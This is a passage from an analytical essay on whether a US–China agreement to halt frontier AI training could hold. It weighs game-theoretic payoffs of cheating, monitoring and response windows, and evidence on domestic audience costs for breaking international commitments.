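| 0.5 | 3.0 | None below 1 |

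At q = 0.5, a cheater can expect a payoff of 3 in each later round, the same as if it had complied. Cheating therefore brings an immediate gain and no expected future loss. Greater patience cannot make a government comply, because a patient government also cares more about the permanent prize.

A government that believes the race to superintelligence is winner-takes-all has little reason to fear reciprocity, because it expects that nobody will be able to respond once the race is won. In the Second World War, by contrast, no first gas attack could have removed the enemy's ability to reply, and fear of retaliation in kind is a common explanation of why the main European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield.

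The cut-off of 0.5 depends on the invented payoffs. If winning were worth 9 per round instead of 5, no discount factor below 1 would be enough once q reached 0.25. The danger of losing control of the winning system would have the opposite effect, because it would make winning worth less.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, include that danger in a simpler model and reach a more hopeful result. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Once one side detects a violation, both race. If winning is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the side that defects first gains only if its chance of winning exceeds 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to about 0.56.

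Unlike q, Aarne and Petrie's probability is the chance of eventually winning a race that both sides run, so a value of 0.5 means that cheating first brought no advantage. They think quick detection would keep it near 0.5. They concede that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI, so defeat should have a higher value than catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.3, for example, the first threshold would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

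### Reneging out of fear

A government may renege even if it has no wish to dominate its rival. Jervis (1978) explains this in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. They all prefer stag to rabbit, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who doubts the others may therefore chase a rabbit himself. If he voices his doubts, the others become more likely to leave too.

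Suppose that a government values a mutual halt at 5, training alone at 3, a race at 1 and halting alone at 0. It will keep the halt if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that its rival is doing the same. If halting alone would instead end its independence, an outcome it values at −10, it needs to be about 85 per cent sure of its rival. Weak evidence of cheating that would not have changed its decision before could now lead it to resume training, even though it values training alone no more than it did.

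Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited in this way "most strongly drives the security dilemma". The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, a government might keep its training clusters in working order during a halt, purely as insurance. Its rival could see this as preparation for a breakout, a rapid or secret advance to gain a lead before others can respond.

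How much this matters depends on how long a state can safely wait. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain could let an aggressor show his intentions and still stop him, but Austria would have been in grave danger by then, so it tried to control events in neighbouring states much earlier. A state with a margin of safety can see what its rival does before deciding how to act. American officials disagreed about whether they had such a margin when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead for a time, while supporters thought that in that case "catastrophe becomes all but certain". A government that thinks q is high sees itself in Austria's position.

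Jervis also writes that the game becomes Chicken if both sides regard a breakdown of cooperation as the worst outcome. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to defect does better to give way. After the danger sign, a government might think that two uncontrolled races were worse than one and keep its halt even if its rival cheated. Fear of cheating would then be a weaker reason to renege, but a ruthless rival could cheat without expecting a response.

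### Why arms control is rare

States seldom make arms control agreements backed by thorough inspections, although such inspections should be enough if fear of cheating were the only obstacle. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from this puzzle. A state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory. The other side would then discover cheating at once and respond, so neither would need to trust the other.

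Their explanation is that a deal must be transparent enough for the monitoring side to detect cheating, but if it reveals too much, that side may prefer to use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own arms. When deterring cheating requires more transparency than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

Iraq, one of their cases, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. The explanation covers these rivalries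 and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. But three cases chosen for their variety cannot show how often the same problem has prevented agreement elsewhere.

The theory implies that states racing to superintelligence could make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating. This would hold even if a cheater could quickly gain a decisive capability and the other side could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of the cheating immediately and be no worse off than if there had never been a deal. Until then, both sides would have saved the cost of an arms race.

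This is consistent with the condition δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5, because q is the chance of winning while the other side is still complying, and perfect monitoring would remove that period. But the argument holds only if complying does not slow a state's response, and in an AI halt it might. A country that had dismantled its largest clusters, or whose researchers had moved to other work, would take longer to respond than if it had never stopped.

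The trade-off between transparency and security could also be severe for AI. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worse when the restricted activity resembles civilian work and takes place alongside other secrets. Both are true of data centres. An inspector who could confirm that a cluster was not training a frontier model might also learn about military software or get close to valuable model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want arms control to restrict the valuable civilian uses of technologies that also have military ones. Verification tools that revealed little beyond whether a state was complying would help with the secrecy problem.

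### The response window

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long a government would have to respond to a breakout, and whether that would be long enough to hold an agreement together. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower therefore needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

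The response window is those 12 months, minus any time the leader needs to restart. It shrinks during a pause because, Gan assumes, both countries keep installing chips and total compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only every year. If the follower breaks out two years into the pause, it starts from the same level of AI as on the first day, but with four times the research capacity. The window is then less than half as long, even though the leader's visible lead hasn't changed.

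To show how this affects an agreement, Gan adds a game with payoffs ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2, a race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. If the other side discovers a breakout in time, it restarts and the cheater gets 1.0. A government is then indifferent between cheating and complying if its chance of being caught within the window is about 32 per cent. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to give that chance.

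Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, they can afford enough monitoring if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Payoff from cooperation after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
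| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so it can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart before a breakout could catch up, so the game no longer applies. Doubling the monitoring cost rules out cooperation from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation can last only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

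These dates are illustrations, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and took the main targets for the pace of AI progress from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The follower's research path is fixed in advance. Findings of cheating are always true and public, unlike the ambiguous intelligence in the opening example. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, which leaves out the security cost that Coe and Vaynman emphasise. The game also covers a single review period, without the repeated dealings that support reciprocity in the standard model. Gan acknowledges that repeated dealings could make an agreement easier.

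Mutual racing is also an equilibrium of the game. If each government expects the other to race, both will race, even after accepting the agreement and paying for the monitoring. Gan therefore shows only that cooperation could hold up to a certain date, and whether it does depends on the kind of expectations Jervis describes.

At 32 per cent, cheating is unprofitable on average, but a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that thought its survival was at stake would probably demand much more monitoring than this minimum.

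The threat to restart also deters only if the leader would rather race than wait. In the main example it would, because racing after discovering a breakout is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But that example assumes a lower risk of catastrophe than the scenario from which Gan took the pace of progress. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster, so the leader would rather keep waiting, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, which eventually makes the threat credible, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan assumes a much lower risk, with a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat is credible immediately, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1 at the baseline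 monitoring cost.

This seems a more serious problem for a conditional AI halt than the shrinking window. A danger sign would trigger the halt, and the more alarming the sign, the less believable it is that a state would respond to another's violation by resuming its own training.

### How decisive would a lead be?

Everything so far depends on how likely a country that breaks out is to win before the other side can respond. That depends on both how quickly AI would improve during the breakout and what the country could do with its lead.

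In Gan's baseline, going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. Progress accelerates, and the second half of the improvement takes only the last three months, so a head start of a few months near the end would be enormous. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI systems able to do AI research might improve their own software very rapidly without more chips. If they are right, a country could make a lot of progress with a modest hidden data centre.

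But forecasts of this speed vary widely. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model in which the median time for the same stretch ranges from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentile ranges from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A six-month lead would matter much less in a transition that took a decade, and the other side would have many chances to notice and respond.

Who breaks out also matters. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader while the leader waits. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The follower's breakout is decisive only if it can use its temporary lead before the leader passes it again.

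A breakout by the leader, or by an equal, is more dangerous. Gan finds that two equal countries can cooperate until month 12.4 if winning takes the equivalent of a 12-month lead, but cannot start cooperating at all if a six-month lead is enough. The country that was behind when a halt began would therefore have more reason to fear a breakout than the country that was ahead. American officials usually describe the danger the other way around.

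The second issue is whether a technical lead would bring victory. Jervis notes that a state with more arms cannot always turn them into political gains. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Both the United States and China now have nuclear weapons, so a country with superintelligence would have to disable the other's nuclear forces, or defend against them, before its lead was decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence probably would make this possible, and that a lead of a year or two could be decisive.

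Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are sceptical of this kind of sudden change. They argue that AI's effects depend on how fast people and organisations can put it to use, which they expect to take decades. Their argument is mainly about the economy, but it partly applies to weapons too, because even a brilliant missile defence design would have to be manufactured and tested. It applies less to cyberattacks, which need no factories.

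A rival might also act before the lead became decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage a competitor's bid for AI dominance by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Sabotage would lower q, but it is retaliation rather than reciprocity, and it would carry some risk of war.

A single round of cheating lasting a few months seems unlikely to give either of two nuclear powers with similar AI programmes a better than even chance of permanent victory. If so, reciprocity could still restrain a patient government in the repeated game, unless it valued victory far above the 5 assumed there. But no one has observed superintelligence, and leaders would act on their own estimates of q. Even a government that was quite sure q was low could renege if it suspected that its rival thought q was high and was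 about to act on that belief.

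## Domestic audience costs: what leaders pay at home for going back on their word

Unlike the reputational and reciprocity costs of reneging, which foreign governments impose, audience costs come from a leader's own public, party or generals. They might therefore still restrain a government that no longer expects its rival to comply. In the earlier numerical example, the gain from an open breach equalled the losses when the government saw a 75 per cent chance that its partner had stopped complying. At that point, a more forgiving audience at home would have given it reason to renege.

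### Why a public threat can be believable

Audience cost theory began as an explanation of how states bargain when war is possible. A leader who threatens to use force may be bluffing, and the other side knows it. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a contest in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

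Suppose a leader would be 4 units worse off after giving up a disputed territory and 7 units worse off after fighting a war over it. The leader would rather give it up, so a private threat to fight should not convince anyone. But if the leader makes the threat in public, and voters would add a penalty of 5 for backing down, giving up the territory would leave the leader 9 units worse off. The leader would now rather fight, and an opponent who understands this should take the threat seriously.

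The penalty of 5 is separate from the loss of the territory, which lowers the leader's payoff by 4 with or without a threat. Snyder and Borghard (2011) insist on this narrow meaning in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. Voters' anger counts as an audience cost only if they are angry that the leader made a threat and didn't carry it out, rather than angry about losing the territory.

Fearon thought that democracies would generally have stronger domestic audiences than dictatorships, and so would be less likely to back down. This is the most popular part of the theory, but it does not follow from his model. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that the model assumes backing down is costly under any political system, and that Fearon offered the link to democracy as a "plausible working hypothesis". We therefore need evidence to determine whether Chinese leaders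 face audience costs.

### From threats to treaties

Snyder and Borghard note that the literature on audience costs generally deals with threats and displays of force during a crisis, not with public commitments that leaders made well in advance. An AI halt would be a promise that a government might have to keep years after signing it, so the theory needs some extra assumptions before it applies.

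Breaking a promise hurts a leader at home only if voters, or whoever else can punish the leader, remember the promise, find out that it was broken, and hold the right person responsible. In a crisis, the leader who backs down is usually the one who made the threat a few weeks earlier. But a halt might have been agreed to by a predecessor from another party, and a president who had campaigned against it could claim that abandoning it fulfilled a campaign promise.

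For audience costs to hold leaders to a treaty, the domestic audience must also dislike broken promises of restraint. A leader who backs down in a crisis gives way to an adversary, whereas one who breaks an AI halt refuses to let an adversary get ahead. If voters mainly dislike weakness, they will punish the first leader and may well applaud the second.

Jack Levy and three colleagues reasoned in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) that if people care about consistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends troops. In their survey experiment, such presidents did lose significant support, though less than presidents who threatened to use force and then did nothing. Breaking a promise to stay out is probably the closest experimental match to breaking an AI halt. But resuming AI training puts no soldiers at risk and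 is much easier for the public to miss than a military deployment, so the penalty might be even smaller.

Treaties do have one advantage over most threats because the commitment is in writing. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that vague threats bring lower audience costs than specific ones. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites a study by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf with a similar result for nuclear threats. A halt triggered by a specified test result would therefore be harder to abandon quietly than one triggered by an institute's judgement that a risk had become unacceptable.

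### Measuring a cost that leaders try to avoid

History is a poor guide to the size of audience costs because leaders who expect heavy punishment try to avoid it. Suppose half of all leaders would lose 20 points of approval for an empty threat and the other half would lose 2. If only the second group ever makes empty threats, a historian will find an average loss of 2 points, although the average across all leaders would be 11. Broken treaties present the same difficulty, since the governments that left treaties in Schmidt's data may have been the ones with the most forgiving voters.

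Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided the problem by putting experiments into public opinion surveys. American respondents read about a country that had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Some then read that the US president had said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders back but had done nothing. In both versions, the invader took over its neighbour and the United States sent no troops. Tomz assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have differed, on average, only in whether they had read about an empty threat.

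Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Tomz also varied the details of the crisis, such as the invader's motives and strength, and the effect appeared under a wide range of conditions. It was larger when the president had gone further before backing down, for example by displaying force as well as threatening it, and it was particularly clear among politically active citizens. When asked why they disapproved, respondents tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence.

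A British experiment only partly supports these findings. Davies and Johns (2013), in *Audience Costs Among the British Public*, found that a prime minister also incurs audience costs for an empty threat, and that these are higher among politically engaged people. But the costs did not rise with escalation, and a limited use of force reduced them because respondents thought it more consistent than doing nothing. The existence of the penalty therefore seems better established than its growth during a crisis, which is central to Fearon's model but matters less for a treaty.

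A real leader may lose less than 16 points. Snyder and Borghard object that a survey draws attention to the broken threat, which real news coverage may not do. Respondents also give their opinion within minutes, whereas an election may be years away. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) adds that people dislike inconsistent politicians on any subject, so their disapproval may have little to do with the country's standing abroad. This last objection damages a theory about national reputation more than an argument about treaties, because a president loses the same support whether voters are worried about America's word or merely dislike politicians who change their minds.

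The size of the penalty also means little unless it is compared with the political damage from the alternative. Trager and Vavreck criticise Tomz for not comparing the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war, so they measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. For an AI halt, the alternative would be keeping the promise and being overtaken by a rival. If a president would lose 16 points of approval for breaking the halt and 30 for being overtaken, domestic politics would favour reneging despite the audience cost.

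### Punishment for making the threat at all

Some of Tomz's respondents may have objected to the threat itself, since the president who backed down had first threatened war and the president who stayed out had not. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) therefore distinguishes an inconsistency cost, for saying one thing and doing another, from a belligerence cost, for threatening force in the first place.

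They separate disapproval of belligerence from disapproval of inconsistency by adding a president who makes the threat and carries it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of people approve of a president who stays out, 52 per cent approve of one who threatens and follows through, and 40 per cent approve of one who threatens and backs down. A comparison like Tomz's, between staying out and backing down, would give an audience cost of 20 points. Of these, 8 are for belligerence, because the president who carried out the threat lost them too, and the other 12 are for inconsistency.

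Kertzer and Brutger conclude that traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. They also find that the reasons for punishing leaders vary considerably with the leader's constituency, so two presidents who break the same promise could be punished quite differently. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) makes the related criticism that earlier experiments mixed up reactions to inconsistency, belligerence and incompetence.

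A promise to stop training AI models threatens nobody, so a leader who broke it would incur no belligerence cost for having made it. In the invented example, at most 12 of the 20 points would carry over to a treaty. The absence of a belligerence cost may also help explain why Levy and his colleagues found a smaller penalty for breaking a promise to stay out than for abandoning a threat.

### The historical critique

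Two historical studies found hardly any audience costs in real crises. Snyder and Borghard studied crises after 1945 in which democracies had threatened authoritarian states, choosing those that seemed most favourable to the theory. They found that leaders rarely make threats they cannot back out of, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches what the leader said before.

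Their clearest case is the Suez crisis of 1956, which began when Egypt's President Nasser nationalised the canal. Britain and France gave Egypt 12 hours to pull its forces back from the canal and let British and French troops occupy positions there. Nasser refused. British and French forces bombed Egyptian airfields and landed at the northern end of the canal, but they stopped about a week after the ultimatum, after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

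This was a very public failure to carry out a threat, and the theory implies that the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, should have suffered for it. Yet just after the cease-fire, 53 per cent of the British public agreed with his handling of the situation. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. Snyder and Borghard argue that this was because the public had never liked the ultimatum. In September, 49 per cent had opposed threatening to send troops and only 34 per cent had supported it, so many people were glad when the government gave up.

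President Jimmy Carter lost public support during the Iran hostage crisis, but Snyder and Borghard attribute this to a policy that voters thought weak. By January 1980, 58 per cent of Americans thought that he should have taken stronger action, but he did not threaten military action to free the hostages until April. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it.

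The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). He studied crises between great powers that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. The course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* list a dozen, from the "War-in-Sight" crisis of 1875 to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Trachtenberg argued that democratic leaders prefer to keep their freedom of action, and that when they commit themselves in public, their opponents don't conclude that the leaders can't back down. During the crisis of 1877–78 between Britain and Russia, for example, Prime Minister Benjamin Disraeli never made a commitment precise enough for anyone to blame him for breaking it.

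Slantchev replies that these two claims are hard to reconcile. If leaders avoid clear commitments because backing out would hurt them at home, then audience costs are real. They would have no reason to avoid commitments that were worthless and that opponents were right to ignore. Slantchev also points out that in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, one of Trachtenberg's own cases, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately aroused nationalist feeling at home. His government suffered heavily when it accepted what Germans saw as a humiliating defeat.

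Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that archives could settle the debate over audience costs. A leader who planned to use public anger as a bargaining tool would be unwise to write this down, since the public might not react as planned if it found out. The absence of such documents is therefore weak evidence against the theory. But Gartzke and Lupu see no compelling empirical case for or against the theory, and they doubt that the public knows enough about foreign policy to do what it requires.

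Another reply accepts that citizens care only about policy. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* presents a formal model in which citizens attach no value to consistency in itself, yet their best strategy is always to punish leaders who start a crisis and then back down. Punishment gives the next leader a reason not to start a crisis carelessly. Voters could likewise punish a leader who broke a treaty's halt on training, so that later leaders could make believable agreements. This would be hard for voters to do if they also thought that resuming training was the right decision.

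The criticism that leaders prefer to be vague applies to AI diplomacy so far. The guardrails that Trump says he and Xi both favour are still undefined, so voters cannot accuse him of abandoning them. A detailed treaty would remove much of this freedom, which is a reason to expect leaders to resist one.

The evidence that the public judges the policy itself is more troubling for an AI halt, because it means the treaty might add little to what people already thought. People who feared losing control of AI would object if their government resumed training, even without a treaty, while people who feared China more might forgive their government for breaking its promise or demand that it do so. Partisanship and the leader's excuses would also affect the penalty.

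### Do Chinese leaders pay audience costs?

Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, but other members of the elite may be able to punish them. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that elites can do what voters do in a democracy if they have a reason to act against the leader and a way to coordinate. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the leader is vulnerable. She tested this on militarised disputes between states and found that democracies were no better than most autocracies at generating audience costs. The main exceptions were regimes built around one person, where the leader controls the careers of everyone who might object.

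China is hard to place in this scheme, and its place may have changed. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated audience costs for 125 countries without having to observe any leader being punished. They modelled repeated disputes, gave each country its own level of audience costs, and looked for the levels that best reproduced which countries had started disputes, stood firm or backed down. Democracies generally had higher costs, especially those with a free press. Among autocracies, costs were higher in those with legal provisions for removing the leader, a group that included China.

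The data cover 1993 to 2007, before China abolished presidential term limits in March 2018. By Weeks's reasoning, a leader who is harder to remove has less to fear from the elite, so the estimates may overstate the audience costs that Xi faces today.

The same study found that audience costs were much lower in democracies with a rival that threatened their existence, such as South Korea, and on average about the same as in autocracies like China. The researchers suggest that voters who are worried about survival care less about saving face and give their leaders more freedom. These estimates concern leaders who back down in disputes, so they do not directly measure the audience costs of breaking a treaty. But if Americans came to see a Chinese superintelligence as a threat to their country's existence, the president's audience costs would probably fall when they were most needed to maintain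 the halt.

Chinese citizens can also put pressure on their government through nationalist protest. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), Jessica Chen Weiss argued that anti-foreign demonstrations are risky for an authoritarian government because they may turn against it and are hard to suppress once they have grown. Allowing them therefore shows foreigners that the government would find it hard to give way, while stopping them early shows that it wants to remain free to compromise. Weiss compared two crises with the United States. Beijing allowed protests after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. American officials drew different conclusions about Chinese resolve in the two cases.

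Survey experiments suggest that the Chinese public reacts to empty threats much as the American public does. In *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Costs in an Authoritarian Regime*, Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen found that Chinese respondents disapproved of a leader who failed to follow through, and connected this with concern for China's international reputation. In *Can China Back Down?*, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that public disapproval of a hypothetical retreat from a confrontation with Japan over disputed islands depended partly on the reason the government gave. This implies that Chinese leaders have some control over how much disapproval they face.

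These experiments show that many Chinese people would disapprove, but disapproval harms a leader only if it has consequences. Dissatisfied Americans can vote against the president's party, while dissatisfied Chinese citizens would have to complain online or protest, and the government can censor the complaints and disperse the protests. The experiments also concern retreats in a confrontation, so they give little reason to think that the Chinese public would object if its government broke a promise of restraint towards the United States.

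Public opinion might even make such a promise harder to keep. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports an experiment in the United States and China that found evidence of the thinking behind the security dilemma in both publics, though it was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other side's perspective often made them favour escalation. If the United States kept its training clusters in working order during a halt, many people in China might therefore want their government to respond.

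### When one side's audience is weaker or harder to see

A domestic audience can help a treaty by restraining a leader who is tempted to renege and by reassuring the other side that the leader will comply. Restraint requires only that the leader expects to be punished for reneging, but the other side must know about that threat to be reassured by it. If senior members of the Chinese Communist Party would turn against a leader who broke an AI halt, the leader might well comply, but American officials who didn't know this would be just as suspicious as before.

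The press makes a large difference to both effects. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs depend on a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded. This applies most strongly to a secret breach. Suppose the audience cost of exposure at home is 2 for either leader, but the American public has a 50% chance of hearing about a secret breach and the Chinese public has a 10% chance. The expected audience cost is then 1 for the American president and 0.2 for the Chinese leader, even though both publics would be equally angry if they knew.

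If Chinese leaders faced almost no audience cost, China's compliance would depend on its concern for its reputation and its fear that the United States would resume training. Those two motives could still be enough, but American officials would know that the third was missing and would probably think Chinese cheating more likely. A weak or invisible audience in China would therefore make it harder for the United States to reach the 85 per cent confidence required in the earlier stag hunt example, and could lead it to renege even if American voters would punish a breach severely.

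Chinese officials might be equally unimpressed by the American audience. Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian leaders tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its behaviour by its character instead of its domestic constraints. In *How do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer and two colleagues found that the American public and a group of elite decision-makers both see democracies as less resolved than autocracies, the opposite of what Fearon expected. The finding is about resolve, so we can't infer from it whether foreigners also think democracies less likely to keep a treaty, but it is a reason not to assume that a visible audience reassures other states.

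Beijing could allow anti-American protests, China's most visible form of audience pressure, to show that it would not tolerate American cheating, which might deter the United States from resuming training. But the same protests would make it harder for Chinese leaders to keep their own side of the halt if the accusation of cheating turned out to be false. Protests also could not show that China meant to comply, since it is hard to imagine the government allowing crowds to demand that China leave its own data centres idle.

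American leaders may misjudge even their own public. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and colleagues compared seven pairs of surveys, covering 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite and 13,687 ordinary Americans between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, and they underestimated how far people respond to cues from international organisations. A president with the same misconception might expect voters to care less about an international halt than they did. The audience cost would then fail to deter the president from resuming training, and the president would discover that cost only afterwards.

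## When the public excuses or demands a broken commitment

When a leader breaks a treaty, voters can react both to the broken promise and to the policy the leader chose instead. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, tried to separate the two reactions by asking about trade, which many people have opinions about whether or not a treaty is involved.

### How much prior opinions matter

In an experiment by Chaudoin, a few thousand Americans read about Arena Inc., a fictional company that made metal brackets for the building industry. A European firm had begun selling similar brackets for less, and Arena would have to lay off workers if builders bought them. The US president had to decide whether to restrict imports. Chaudoin randomly assigned people to read different objections to the restrictions. Some read that restrictions would violate free trade agreements and that Europe would sue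 at the World Trade Organization. Others read that more expensive brackets would lead to job losses in construction. A third group read only that the restrictions would do more harm than good, and a fourth read no objection. Everyone then learned that the president had imposed the restrictions.

The president's decision had the approval of 68.8 per cent of people who had read no objection and 58.0 per cent of those who knew that it violated an agreement. The other objections had no statistically significant effect. The drop of about 11 points looks like an ordinary audience cost, but its size varied with people's answers to a later question about whether the government should encourage international trade.

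| View on international trade | Approval with no objection | Approval when restrictions broke an agreement | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| Discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |
| Neither | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |

Supporters of free trade already had a reason to dislike the restrictions, so the agreement made little difference to them. Almost nine in ten protectionists approved of the restrictions even when they knew the president had broken an agreement. People without a view were the easiest to sway, though even the vague objection lowered their approval by 7.6 points.

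These groups were fairly small. The two smaller drops could be due to chance, and the 14-point drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Chaudoin's figures imply that the difference between the groups could easily be chance too. A follow-up experiment is more convincing. Before reading the same story, half of the respondents answered questions about unemployment and cheap foreign labour that encouraged them to dislike trade. Learning about the broken agreement lowered approval by only 2.4 points among those who answered these questions, compared with about 10 points among the rest.

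Opinions about the policy mattered much more than the agreement did. When no objection was mentioned, protectionists were almost 38 points more likely to approve than free traders, while the largest effect of the agreement was 14 points. The same would probably be true of an AI halt, because people tend to have strong views about national security. Many voters may have no opinion about AI training when a government signs a treaty, and they are the people most likely to mind if it breaks the treaty. But few would still be undecided after weeks of news about a rival's secret data centres, because the news would affect voters much as Chaudoin's questions about unemployment affected respondents.

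Chaudoin also asked why people object to broken agreements. In a survey of about 500 people, some read that the restrictions would break a promise, others that Europe would retaliate, and others that the World Trade Organization would rule them illegal. Each argument lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, although the effect of the broken promise was not quite statistically significant. All three arguments would be weaker if voters thought the rival had cheated on an AI halt first. Many voters would feel that a promise to a cheat no longer counts. The rival could not retaliate by starting to train, because it would already be training. And Article 60 of the Vienna Convention may make the government's response lawful.

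Concern about the country's reputation might survive better, partly because people may exaggerate the damage. In a pair of matching surveys, Americans and South Koreans read that South Korea had broken a security treaty on the treatment of prisoners. South Koreans expected Americans to distrust their country on other kinds of agreement too, but Americans' distrust was weaker for agreements less related to the broken treaty. Voters might therefore punish a leader for more reputational damage than the country suffers.

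### Excuses based on new information

Leaders who change course usually explain why. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested one such explanation in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). Like Tomz, they found that a president who makes an empty threat loses support. But when the president said new information showed that intervention was not in the national interest, 39 per cent approved, compared with 33 per cent for a president who had never made a threat. The difference was not statistically significant, but the penalty for backing down had disappeared.

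Levy and colleagues used the same excuse in their 2014 experiment on 2,226 Americans, and also applied it to presidents who sent troops after promising to stay out.

| What the president finally did | Approval if this matched the earlier statement | Approval if it did not | Approval if it did not, but the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent no troops | 51% | 29% | 65% |
| Sent troops | 53% | 41% | 51% |

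A broken promise to stay out cost the president 12 points, and citing new information recovered 10 of them.

When the president gave no explanation, some respondents seem to have supplied the excuse themselves. Respondents were 8 points more likely to believe that new information had led to a broken promise to stay out than to an abandoned threat. A president who resumed AI training might therefore get some benefit of the doubt without explaining why.

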